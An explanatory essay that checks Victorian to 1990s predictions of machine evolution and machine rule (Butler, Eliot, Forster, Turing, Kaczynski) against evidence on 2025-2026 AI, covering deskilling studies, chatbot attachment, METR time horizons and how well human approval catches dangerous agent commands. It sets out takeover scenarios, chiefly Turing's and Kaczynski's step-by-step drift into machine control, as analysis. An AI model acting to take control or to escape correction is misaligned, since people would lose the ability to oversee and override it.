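# Which early predictions about machine evolution fit the AI systems of today

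## What did the early writers predict, and how can their claims be checked?

Machine evolution is the idea that machines develop much as living species do. Each new design differs a little from the last, people keep and copy the designs that work, and later machines descend from earlier ones. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and within four years writers were applying his argument to steam engines and watches. Several of them claimed that machines would eventually rule, replace or absorb the people who build them. For more than a century, readers had few ways to test such claims. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so at least some of the claims can now be checked.

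### Eight texts, from 1863 to 1995

Samuel Butler sailed to New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep, and read Darwin there. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he had signed "Cellarius". The letter traced machinery from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat, and Butler remarked that machines had advanced far faster than animals or plants. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and the only remedy he offered was to destroy every machine immediately. He added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

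Two years later Butler argued against his own letter in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"), an essay printed in *The Press* on 29 July 1865 and reprinted with the letter in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). He wrote that a "previous correspondent", meaning himself, was wrong to treat machines as separate beings and to expect "their final triumph over mankind". He now described machines as extra limbs. An umbrella was an organ for wet weather, a pocket-book held its owner's memory, and a railway train was a giant foot that five hundred people could own at once. On this view, machinery is how human beings evolve, and the rich, who can attach the most limbs, are the most highly organized specimens.

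The longest version of the successor argument is in three chapters of Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country whose people have destroyed their more advanced machines. The chapters, "The Book of the Machines", present the treatise that persuaded them to do so. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thinking about self-reproducing machines, Butler's new idea was collective reproduction. No engine builds a copy of itself, but he pointed out that other machines make nearly every machine, and he compared a complicated machine to "a city or society". He also feared that the human body, with less and less to do, "might become purely rudimentary".

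The novelist George Eliot's *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879) is a comic dialogue from her last book. Its narrator imagines machines that reach "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction" and do everything better than people, but without consciousness. Natural selection then drives humans "altogether out of the field". The narrator's friend Trost answers that "when we cease, they cease", because machines are only extensions of the human organism.

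E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes a humanity that lives underground, one person to a room. A worldwide Machine brings food, music and medicine at the press of a button, and people know one another through glowing plates. They come to worship the Machine. Nobody understands it as a whole, so nobody can repair it when it starts to fail, and the people die when it stops.

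Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science, discussed the subject seriously in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on a BBC radio discussion program from Manchester. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He told his listeners that they could find the idea in *Erewhon*.

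Only one of the eight texts, *Artificial Life* (1991), has the form of a scientific forecast. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin wrote it for a symposium on the next fifty to a hundred years, and they expected artificial organisms that reproduce and evolve to appear within that time.

The last text is *Industrial Society and Its Future*, a manifesto by Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. He offered to stop the bombings if a major newspaper published it, and *The Washington Post* printed it in September 1995. In one passage, he claims that people will let machines make more and more of their decisions until people can no longer take back control.

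### The claims as tests

Most of these texts combine several claims, which have to be separated before they can be checked. Here, dependence means that people can no longer do without a machine, or could do so only with great difficulty. Delegation means handing a machine a task or decision that a person could have kept. People can delegate a great deal without becoming dependent, as long as they can still do the work themselves.

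| Writer | Date | Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | 1863 | People come to depend on machines and cannot give them up | Work stops, or costs far more, when an AI system goes down | People return to older methods at little cost |
| Butler | 1865 | Machines are added human limbs and never rivals | AI systems act only on their users' aims and enlarge what those users can do | AI systems pursue aims that no user or developer gave them |
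| Butler, Eliot | 1863, 1879 | Machines may come to reproduce without people | A machine makes working copies of itself and supplies its own parts, hardware and energy | Every copy still needs people to provide some of these |
| Butler | 1863 | Machines will treat people kindly | AI systems reliably do what benefits the people they serve | They deceive or harm those people, or serve others at their expense |
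| Butler, Eliot | 1863, 1879 | Machine minds will be unlike ours: free of passion, or without consciousness | Models reason in ways, and toward ends, that have no human counterpart | Their concepts, mistakes and apparent emotions resemble human ones |
| Forster | 1909 | People lose skills and first-hand knowledge, and nobody understands the whole system | Users perform worse without the machine than they did before they had it | Skills hold steady or improve |
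| Turing | 1951 | Machines will take control | AI systems settle important matters and people cannot overrule them | People can stop or correct the systems, and do |
| Farmer and Belin | 1991 | Artificial organisms will reproduce and evolve beyond their first design, by about 2040 to 2090 | Digital organisms keep producing new kinds of adaptation unaided | By 2090 such evolution still stalls or needs human help |
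| Kaczynski | 1995 | People will hand over decisions step by step until they cannot take them back | Institutions find that they can no longer run without machine decisions | Institutions withdraw decisions from machines that perform badly |

The predictions in these rows are not independent. Butler hoped machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and breed them. But he allowed that machines might one day develop their own reproductive organs. That would remove his reason for expecting kindness, though the machines might still be kind. Eliot's narrator brings in natural selection only after the machines can repair and reproduce themselves. Much of the argument that machines will replace people therefore depends on whether machines can reproduce, which is a narrower question than "supremacy" and easier to check.

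### What it takes to evolve

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies become more common. In 1970 the American biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), some kinds leave more offspring than others (differences in reproductive success), and offspring resemble their parents (heredity). Selection follows wherever all three hold, even among individuals without genes or flesh, so the argument can extend to machines.

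Butler had worked through an example in 1862, in a newspaper dialogue that Darwin praised for "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory. Settlers' cats were multiplying on the New Zealand sheep runs and had eaten most of the quail. When food ran short, Butler reasoned, famine would kill the weaker and less cunning cats, and the survivors would pass on whatever slight advantage had saved them. To use invented numbers, suppose 10 of 100 cats hunt well. Each good hunter leaves two surviving kittens, every other cat leaves one, and the kittens hunt as their parents did. The number of good hunters doubles each generation, while the number of others stays at 90. After four generations there are 160 good hunters, and their share of the population has risen from 10 percent to 64 percent. In general, if one kind leaves *w* times as many offspring as the other, the ratio of the first kind to the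 second grows by a factor of *w* each generation. Here *w* is 2.

The change stops if any one condition is missing. If all the cats hunt equally well, there are no differences to select. If good hunters leave no more kittens than the rest, their share stays at 10 percent. If kittens don't resemble their parents, each generation starts again from the same mixture, however many good hunters survived the last famine.

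Machines fit this scheme awkwardly. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts how the American botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin's, applied it to boats in 1860. Builders add a new rig or rudder to an old boat, the best sorts stay in use and the others disappear. "If boats could engender", Gray wrote, the variations would spread as they do among domestic cattle. Because boats cannot reproduce, boatbuilders do the copying. Butler likewise wrote that among machines "subservience to the use of man" had played the part of natural selection. Domestication is evolution in which humans, rather than famine or predators, control which individuals reproduce. It gave farmers their sheep, and it still meets Lewontin's conditions.

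None of the Victorians pictured the way a modern AI model is made. A deep learning model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. Engineers typically begin with random weights. A language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or fragment of a word. A program then measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Computers repeat this over trillions of words. The model is then trained further on examples that people have written or chosen and on tasks that people or programs grade. The weights are a file that can be copied exactly and run on thousands of computers at once. Some months later the company trains a successor, sometimes from the old weights and sometimes from fresh ones, usually with much of the same data and code, and eventually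 retires the older model. A model and the later models that derive from it form a lineage.

Applying Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to AI models requires care. Training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights rather than letting rival sets leave more or fewer copies, so it is not itself natural selection. Exact copying provides perfect heredity but no variation. Variation arises when developers try several versions of a model, and differences in success arise when they build on some versions and drop others, or when customers choose which model to run.

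### Verdicts and traps

Each claim gets one of four verdicts. *Borne out* means that the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, or the people who use them, already show what the claim describes, in the sense its author intended. *Partly borne out* means that a separable part of the claim holds, or that the whole claim holds only in some settings, as when a machine does something once in a laboratory, with help. *Not borne out so far* means that the evidence contradicts the claim or fails to support it. This verdict includes "so far" because most authors set no deadline. *Not yet due* means that the author set a deadline that has not passed. If an author also named a cause, the claim counts as *borne out* only if the cause is right too.

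Butler is the hardest case because he disowned the whole idea. Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought the machine chapters mocked Darwin. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called the notion that machines would supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory" that he had developed "for mere fun". He explained that his real target was *The Analogy of Religion*, a 1736 theological work by Joseph Butler, and that he had wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition. He hinted at the same target in a preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, where he wrote of a "specious misuse of analogy".

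The letter does not settle whether Butler was joking, because it was an apology to a man he admired and feared he had offended, which gave him every reason to play the chapters down. He had also published three versions of the argument in nine years, which suggests he took it seriously. But he argued the other side too. An enlarged version of the 1863 letter appeared in a London paper on 1 July 1865, and four weeks later *The Press* printed his essay calling the same view a mistake. A writer who argues both sides will probably be right about something, so a correct claim is not good evidence of foresight. Each claim can still be tested, and the verdicts here apply to the claims, whatever the writers believed.

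Eliot similarly distanced herself from the claims in her text. When Trost demands to know whose premises these are, the chapter's narrator replies that "Nobody really holds them." In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the chapter, Helen Small calls it "strikingly prescient", though more for its picture of how people would argue about machines than for the machines themselves. That seems right, but predicting the argument is different from predicting what machines would do.

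Fiction is also hard to check because a story about the future is often about the author's present. Emelie Jonsson, in *Man is the Measure*, reads Forster's tale as a response to the rapid industrialization of his own time. If an author exaggerates a trend of 1909, the story will resemble any later society in which that trend has continued. The Los Angeles Times, in *A great author foresaw our discontent with the ‘Internet of Things’* (2015), matched the story to the fashion for networked household devices, but other readers can match it just as easily to video calls or chatbots. A story that fits each new technology is too general to count as a forecast of any of them. Readers can still test a definite statement within it, such as the claim that nobody understands the Machine as a whole.

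Some apparent predictions were already true when they were made. Butler wrote in 1863 that machinery was "even at this present time employed in begetting machinery", and Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, had marveled at "machines making machines" in an 1844 novel. Today's automated factories therefore don't count as successful predictions for either writer. A writer deserves credit only for claims that go beyond what he could already observe, as Butler's did when he imagined machines that reproduce without human help.

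Several early predictions have no firm deadline, so they can never be proved wrong. Butler called the supremacy of machines "simply a question of time", Turing spoke of "some stage", and Eliot's narrator looks ahead "a thousand years or so". Farmer and Belin made a claim that was easier to prove wrong, although even they wrote only that the new organisms were "likely". Vague nouns also make predictions hard to test. "Supremacy" could mean that machines command armies or that office workers depend on them, and a sympathetic reader will pick whichever has happened. Deciding in advance what would count for and against a claim limits this freedom but doesn't remove it, because anyone who writes such tests today already knows roughly how AI has turned out.

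The surviving record of early predictions is also selective. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a discussion club in Cambridge. He described a machine that learns by tightening the bands between wheels that turn together. The machine might also build others like itself, with slight accidental differences, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. This description states Lewontin's conditions more clearly than Butler's letter does, but according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, it did not enter the scientific literature until 1994. Historians had a reason to look for Marshall's papers because he became famous as an economist, but nobody knows how many forgotten papers made wrong predictions.

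Interest in even the famous texts changes with fashion. Critics mostly ignored Forster's story for much of the twentieth century, according to *Great Books* in Engelsberg Ideas, which now finds in it an "unsettling resemblance" to the present. Butler's letter also resurfaced on social media, and Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* presented it as a prophecy. People now cite the line about "our own successors" as proof of his foresight, but the passage is missing from *The Press*'s own 1935 reprint of the letter. They forget what the writers got wrong, such as Butler's suggestion in the same letter that watches might drive clocks to extinction, and the airships and pneumatic post in Forster's world of glowing screens.

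A complete list of predictions allows a fairer test. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, published one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge whether each innovation had arrived in time. Fewer than half had. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication succeeded, including pocket telephones, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed the success in computing to steady trends in the underlying technology, which forecasters could extend.

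Albright's procedure avoids several of these problems. Kahn and Wiener had set the list and the deadline before anyone knew the outcomes, and Albright counted the misses as well as the hits. But judges must still decide whether a loosely worded item came true, and they know what has happened since. An easy forecast counts as much as a bold one. Forecasts within one field tend to succeed or fail together, so a hundred items provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests. A score of 50 percent also means little unless it is compared with the score of a simpler method, such as extending every trend in a straight line. The early writers on machine evolution provide much less evidence. They made nine claims, only one with a deadline, and all nine come from texts that people remember partly because they seem to fit today's systems. A percentage based on those claims would be worthless, so it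 is more useful to ask which part of each claim held and whether it held for the reason its author gave.

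## Do people lose skills to machines, as Butler and Forster foresaw?

Butler and Forster both expected people to decline as machines improved, but in different ways. Butler described a physical decline passed on by inheritance. In *The Machines*, the last of the *Erewhon* chapters on the subject, he gives the idea to a fictional author who defends machines as extra limbs and sees only one serious danger in them. Machines would "so equalise men's powers", and so ease competition, that people with a weak physique would escape notice and pass the weakness on to their children. After enough generations, the whole human body might shrink to a remnant. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Eliot similarly feared that reliance on machines would leave people "pale, pulpy, and cretinous".

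The decline Forster describes is mostly a matter of habit. Vashti, his main character, knows several thousand people but can hardly bear to be near anyone. She sees her son Kuno on a plate that doesn't show the nuances of his expression, and thinks the picture is good enough. A popular lecturer tells his audience to "Beware of first-hand ideas!" and to learn instead what one writer thought another had thought. A passenger who drops a book on the way to an airship feels his arm muscles to see how they failed, and leaves the book on the floor. The Machine's workers each know their own duties, but nobody understands "the monster as a whole".

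Experiments with today's AI mostly test Forster's prediction, because a skill can fade in months while inherited physique changes only over generations. People may do badly without a machine because they have lost a skill, because they never learned it, or because they sensibly left the task to the machine, as most adults leave long division to a calculator. People often call all three cases "dependence", but the evidence for each is different.

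### Lost skill: doctors without their software

The best-known study of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the large bowel with a camera. A standard measure of doctors' performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centers installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

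*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was installed with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors who did them had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, or 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the drop reflects lost skill, it fits Forster's claim, which requires that experienced people do worse without the machine than they did before they had it. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that the doctors had come to rely on the software too much.

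The detection rate may have fallen for reasons other than lost skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to see more patients from the waiting list. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could have lowered the rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. But even with the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, below the 28.4 percent they had found unaided in the first period. A change in patients or workload would explain lower rates both with and without the software. So would lost skill combined with rather weak software, and the difference with the software on could also be chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary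 University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the software, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the software, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' characteristics, neither group's unaided performance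 had changed significantly.

The two results may both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once the software is gone. If so, the harm is closer to inattention than to lost skill, because doctors look less hard when they expect a prompt and recover when they know that none will come. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary improvement over the years could have hidden some decline.

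Two studies of 32 doctors performing one procedure are limited evidence for claims about professionals in general. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

### Skill never acquired: students and programmers

There is more evidence on learners, and it is more worrying, although the results are mixed. Researchers usually report these effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A drop of one standard deviation moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 16th percentile.

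Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to Fan's summary in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those with the assistant scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 23rd percentile. They also did not finish significantly faster. Screen recordings showed that programmers who asked the assistant questions tended to learn more than those who handed it the work. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who were keener to learn may simply have asked more questions.

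Bastani and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the cause, because they varied the tool. They gave about a thousand high-school students ordinary GPT-4, a version that offered hints instead of solutions, or no AI. Students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 percent better than the no-AI group on practice problems, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students with the hint-giving version did 127 percent better in practice, with no detectable loss on the exam. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the harm in this trial came from how the tool responded to students and was avoidable.

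In a smaller study, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who wrote code with AI remembered less of it than students who wrote without AI. Immediately afterwards, 48 percent of the 29 AI users could accurately recall a line of their own program, compared with 85 percent of the 26 others. When asked again later, 41 percent of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the others. The students without AI also spent longer on one task, 11.4 minutes against 5.9, so some of their advantage may come from the extra time with the code, which AI users could in principle spend too.

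Good results with AI can also hide poor skill. In the logic-puzzle experiment *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. Their scores with help overstated what they could do alone, which suggests that a teacher or employer who sees only assisted work will overestimate people's skill. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so the gap between the groups is poor evidence that AI reduced anyone's skill.

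In several trials, by contrast, people learned more with AI. The largest is reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), in which university instructors built AI tools for their own courses. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and technology, over three semesters. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later, and measured learning with assessments on which students could not use AI, typically supervised paper exams. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

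This trial is the strongest evidence that AI need not weaken learners, because it measures unaided performance in real courses over whole semesters. However, the effect could be quite small, and the trial cannot show which tools worked. An instructor who redesigns a course around AI also thinks carefully about the course, and students may have benefited from that as well as from the software.

Other trials found that AI can teach. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Fan also reports a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised 211 participants' later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had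 asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that people learn when they do the thinking and the machine explains, hints or criticizes, but not when the machine supplies the answer. This fits older research, which found that people often retain what they learn longer when practice takes effort than when it goes smoothly. Fan considers the explanation a strong candidate but not established, because researchers have randomly assigned the tools people use but never how people think while using them.

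Nobody yet knows which pattern prevails outside experiments. Fan cites an Anthropic report on 574,740 student conversations, nearly half of which consisted of an instruction and an answer with little engagement. That sounds like the harmful kind of use, but the conversations don't show what the students could do afterwards. A separate study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform did include tests. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the problems that AI could do, and their supervised scores fell while their unsupervised scores rose. The study is observational, so other changes in those years could have contributed, though few of them would push the two scores in opposite directions.

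### Division of labor: calculators and satellite navigation

People have given up many skills to machines and tools without much regret. Butler wrote in 1865 that a man's memory "goes in a pocket-book", and he saw this as progress. Older devices help show when that attitude is reasonable.

Ellington (2003), in a meta-analysis of 54 studies of school mathematics, found that calculator use did not hinder the development of mathematical skills, despite fears that children would never learn arithmetic. Skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. Schools kept teaching arithmetic and decided when pupils could use calculators, much as the instructors in the 19-university trial decided when their tools would give an answer.

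Satellite navigation looks more like a case of lost skill. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 drivers and found worse spatial memory among those who had used GPS more over their lives. They retested 13 of them three years later, and the heaviest users had declined the most. Thirteen people are too few to settle the matter. Even if the decline is real, many drivers would accept it, because a wrong turn delays them by a few minutes and the device is nearly always in the car.

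A division of labor therefore makes sense when the machine is available whenever people need it, and when its mistakes are rare, minor or easy to notice. Calculators meet all of these conditions. A language model is riskier because it can produce a fluent wrong answer, and noticing the error often takes the skill that the user has stopped practicing. A programmer doesn't need to remember code that is stored in a file, but does need to understand it to judge whether the model has repaired it or broken something else. The Polish doctors were in a similar position because they had the software on only some of their working days, and a missed growth can become a cancer.

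As AI systems improve, the case for leaving work to them gets stronger, and some of today's "deskilling" will seem as minor as the loss of long division. People need the most skill during the transition, when a machine is usually right but occasionally makes mistakes that matter. Whether institutions could still take the work back is a separate question from whether any one person could.

### Comfort from chatbots

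Forster's characters also depend on the Machine emotionally. When Vashti is frightened, she strokes its instruction book and is "comforted". Chatbots can reply, which makes such attachment easier to form, and companies have begun to measure it.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9 percent of conversations with its Claude model were about emotional support, advice or companionship, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent. Both companies have a reason to prefer low numbers, and both used software to classify the conversations. Neither figure covers apps made mainly for companionship. Such use may be much more common among young people. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media,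 an American nonprofit, about a third of teenagers said they had used AI companions for social interaction or relationships. These uses range from practicing a conversation to romance, and most are probably not dependence.

It is also hard to tell whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned them to different voices and topics. People who used it more each day were lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so the trial does not show that heavy use caused the loneliness.

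The isolation Forster described also has causes older than today's AI. According to the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness, Americans' average time alone rose from 285 minutes a day in 2003 to 309 in 2019, years before ChatGPT existed. The glowing plates in the story connect people to one another, so they are a better prediction of video calls than of conversations with a machine.

### Verdicts

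Butler's inherited decline is *not borne out so far*, but chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, much less than one human generation. Even if Butler was right that machines stop strength from affecting who has children, the share of strong people would stay roughly the same, because strong and weak people would have equally many children. Removing selection stops improvement, but decline also requires either a slow build-up of harmful mutations or selection against strength. Forster saw this more clearly. In his story, the authorities kill infants who promise to be strong and refuse to let the muscular Kuno become a father, so the decline comes from selective breeding, as in domestication, and has little to do with idleness.

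Butler's argument that machines would hide differences between people holds up better for learned skills than for bodies, although he did not apply it to skills himself. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, starts from the point that two people can produce the same work with AI while only one of them is learning. On an open practice site, stronger signs of AI-reliant practice went with slower growth in skill, except among users who had also qualified for contests that ban AI. Qualifying seems to identify those who use AI to supplement their practice, a difference Butler thought machines would keep hidden. His claim about hidden differences is *partly borne out*. But machines do not reliably equalize people. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors were already finding more polyps than their seniors, and the software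 widened the gap.

Forster's claim that people lose skills is *partly borne out*. Learners who let AI do the work often fail to acquire the skill, but well-designed teaching with AI can help them acquire it. For skills people already have, the evidence is one worrying study and one reassuring one.

Forster's prediction about second-hand ideas has also partly come true. The lecturers in his story compile talks about the sea from earlier talks about the sea, and a chatbot trained on text answers in much the same way. Students readily take such answers, but mostly because they are quick. Forster went further and predicted a society that considers direct observation vulgar, and nothing in the evidence on AI resembles that.

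Forster was right that nobody would understand the machine as a whole. This is true of large AI models because no engineer chose their weights, though few people in 1909 could have explained a whole telephone network either. In his story, this ignorance matters because nobody can repair the Machine, but engineers today regularly correct, retrain and replace models they only partly understand, so his prediction is *partly borne out*. He also pictured people living apart. That is *not borne out so far* as a consequence of AI, because the trend toward time alone began earlier and no trial has yet shown that chatbots add to it.

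## Have decisions passed to machines, and can they be taken back?

An institution can become unable to work without machines even if all its employees keep their skills. A bank's staff may all be able to add, but they could not settle a day's payments by hand. Kaczynski (1995) argued in *Industrial Society and Its Future* that this kind of dependence would put machines in control of society without anyone intending it.

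### Kaczynski's argument

Kaczynski makes the argument in paragraphs 171 to 178. He assumes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, so machines do all the work. People then either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control of them.

If the machines decide, Kaczynski expects neither a deliberate surrender by people nor a seizure of power by machines. He thinks people would "drift" into dependence, in four steps:

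1. Society's problems become more complex and machines become more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. The decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines are then "in effective control".
4. People can no longer switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

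The argument doesn't require machines to want power or people to be foolish, since accepting a better decision is sensible. Its third step is the weakest, because people can often judge a decision they could not have made. The managers of an electricity company may not understand how their software balances the grid, but they notice when the power fails, and they can buy different software. Complexity puts machines in control only if people also cannot judge the results or find a substitute. The fourth step depends on how quickly people would have to replace the machines, since a company that could not survive tonight without its software might still replace it over five years.

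Butler's 1863 test was simpler than Kaczynski's, holding that people who cannot destroy their machines already serve them. By that test, people serve their sewers, because a city cannot do without them, but sewers make no decisions. Machines rule people only if people both depend on them and let them make decisions. Kaczynski's version is better because it includes both conditions. Butler's letter and Kaczynski's manifesto both call for destruction soon. The manifesto's reason is that the larger the system grows, the more damage its breakdown does.

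Kaczynski expected most people to be no better off even if humans kept control of the machines. The average man might control his own car or computer, but "a tiny elite" would control the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labor. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, while a humane one might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A kind-hearted elite would supply everyone's physical needs and give them hobbies, which Kaczynski compared to the life of domestic animals.

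In paragraph 208 he distinguishes "small-scale technology", which a small community can use without outside help, from "organization-dependent technology", which needs a large society. When the Roman Empire fell, village craftsmen could still build water wheels, but the aqueducts decayed and nobody rebuilt them. By this definition AI is organization-dependent. Anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds, but the largest models run only in data centers, which need specialized chips and a lot of electricity. The few companies that operate those data centers can stop a model more easily than a government could find and break every water wheel. An open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, is much harder to recall.

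### How much work AI can take over

The best-known measure of what people could delegate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR rates the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and a curve describes the decline:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* describes how steeply that chance falls as *t* increases. The "time horizon", *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

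*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizon of any one model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the tasks used at the time were nearly too easy for the best models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling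 time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Most delegation also requires far more than a 50 percent success rate. If *β* were 1, an invented value, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes or less. Nobody has a good measurement of the real 99 percent horizon. METR (2026) cautioned in January that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each task length, almost none of them faulty. It also noted that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

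Models are weaker still where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But models are improving at this work. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

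This pattern is a problem for Kaczynski's third step. AI does best on work that people or programs can check, and people who can check a machine's decisions can also reject them. His argument requires machines that excel at decisions whose results nobody can judge. Such machines may come, but the trend in software does not show that they will.

A model's abilities also differ from what people let it do. In a passage that the website Ftrain quotes, Anthropic compared a METR horizon of nearly five hours with its own records of Claude Code, its programming agent. In those records, 99.9 percent of the agent's uninterrupted turns lasted less than about 42 minutes, and the typical turn was much shorter. The two numbers measure different things, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and an agent may work faster. But Anthropic noted that the agent also stops to ask questions and its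 users interrupt it. They still use it a great deal, an average of 20 hours a week according to Anthropic.

### Who checks the decisions

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user's permission before it acted. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Such a high rate could be sensible, since most commands are harmless, so the share of harmful commands that people stopped matters more. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a post by the software company Unless, reports that in Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers, human review caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89 percent. By August 2026 Anthropic had made the automated check the default on its individual and team plans.

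This case fits Kaczynski's second step more closely than any other documented case. People let software decide whether a machine could act because the software made that decision better than they did. Anthropic designed the trial and has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. Even so, a person who clicks "yes" to nearly everything provides little protection, and requiring the click would not restore control. Users can still change the default, and people still decide what the automated check should block.

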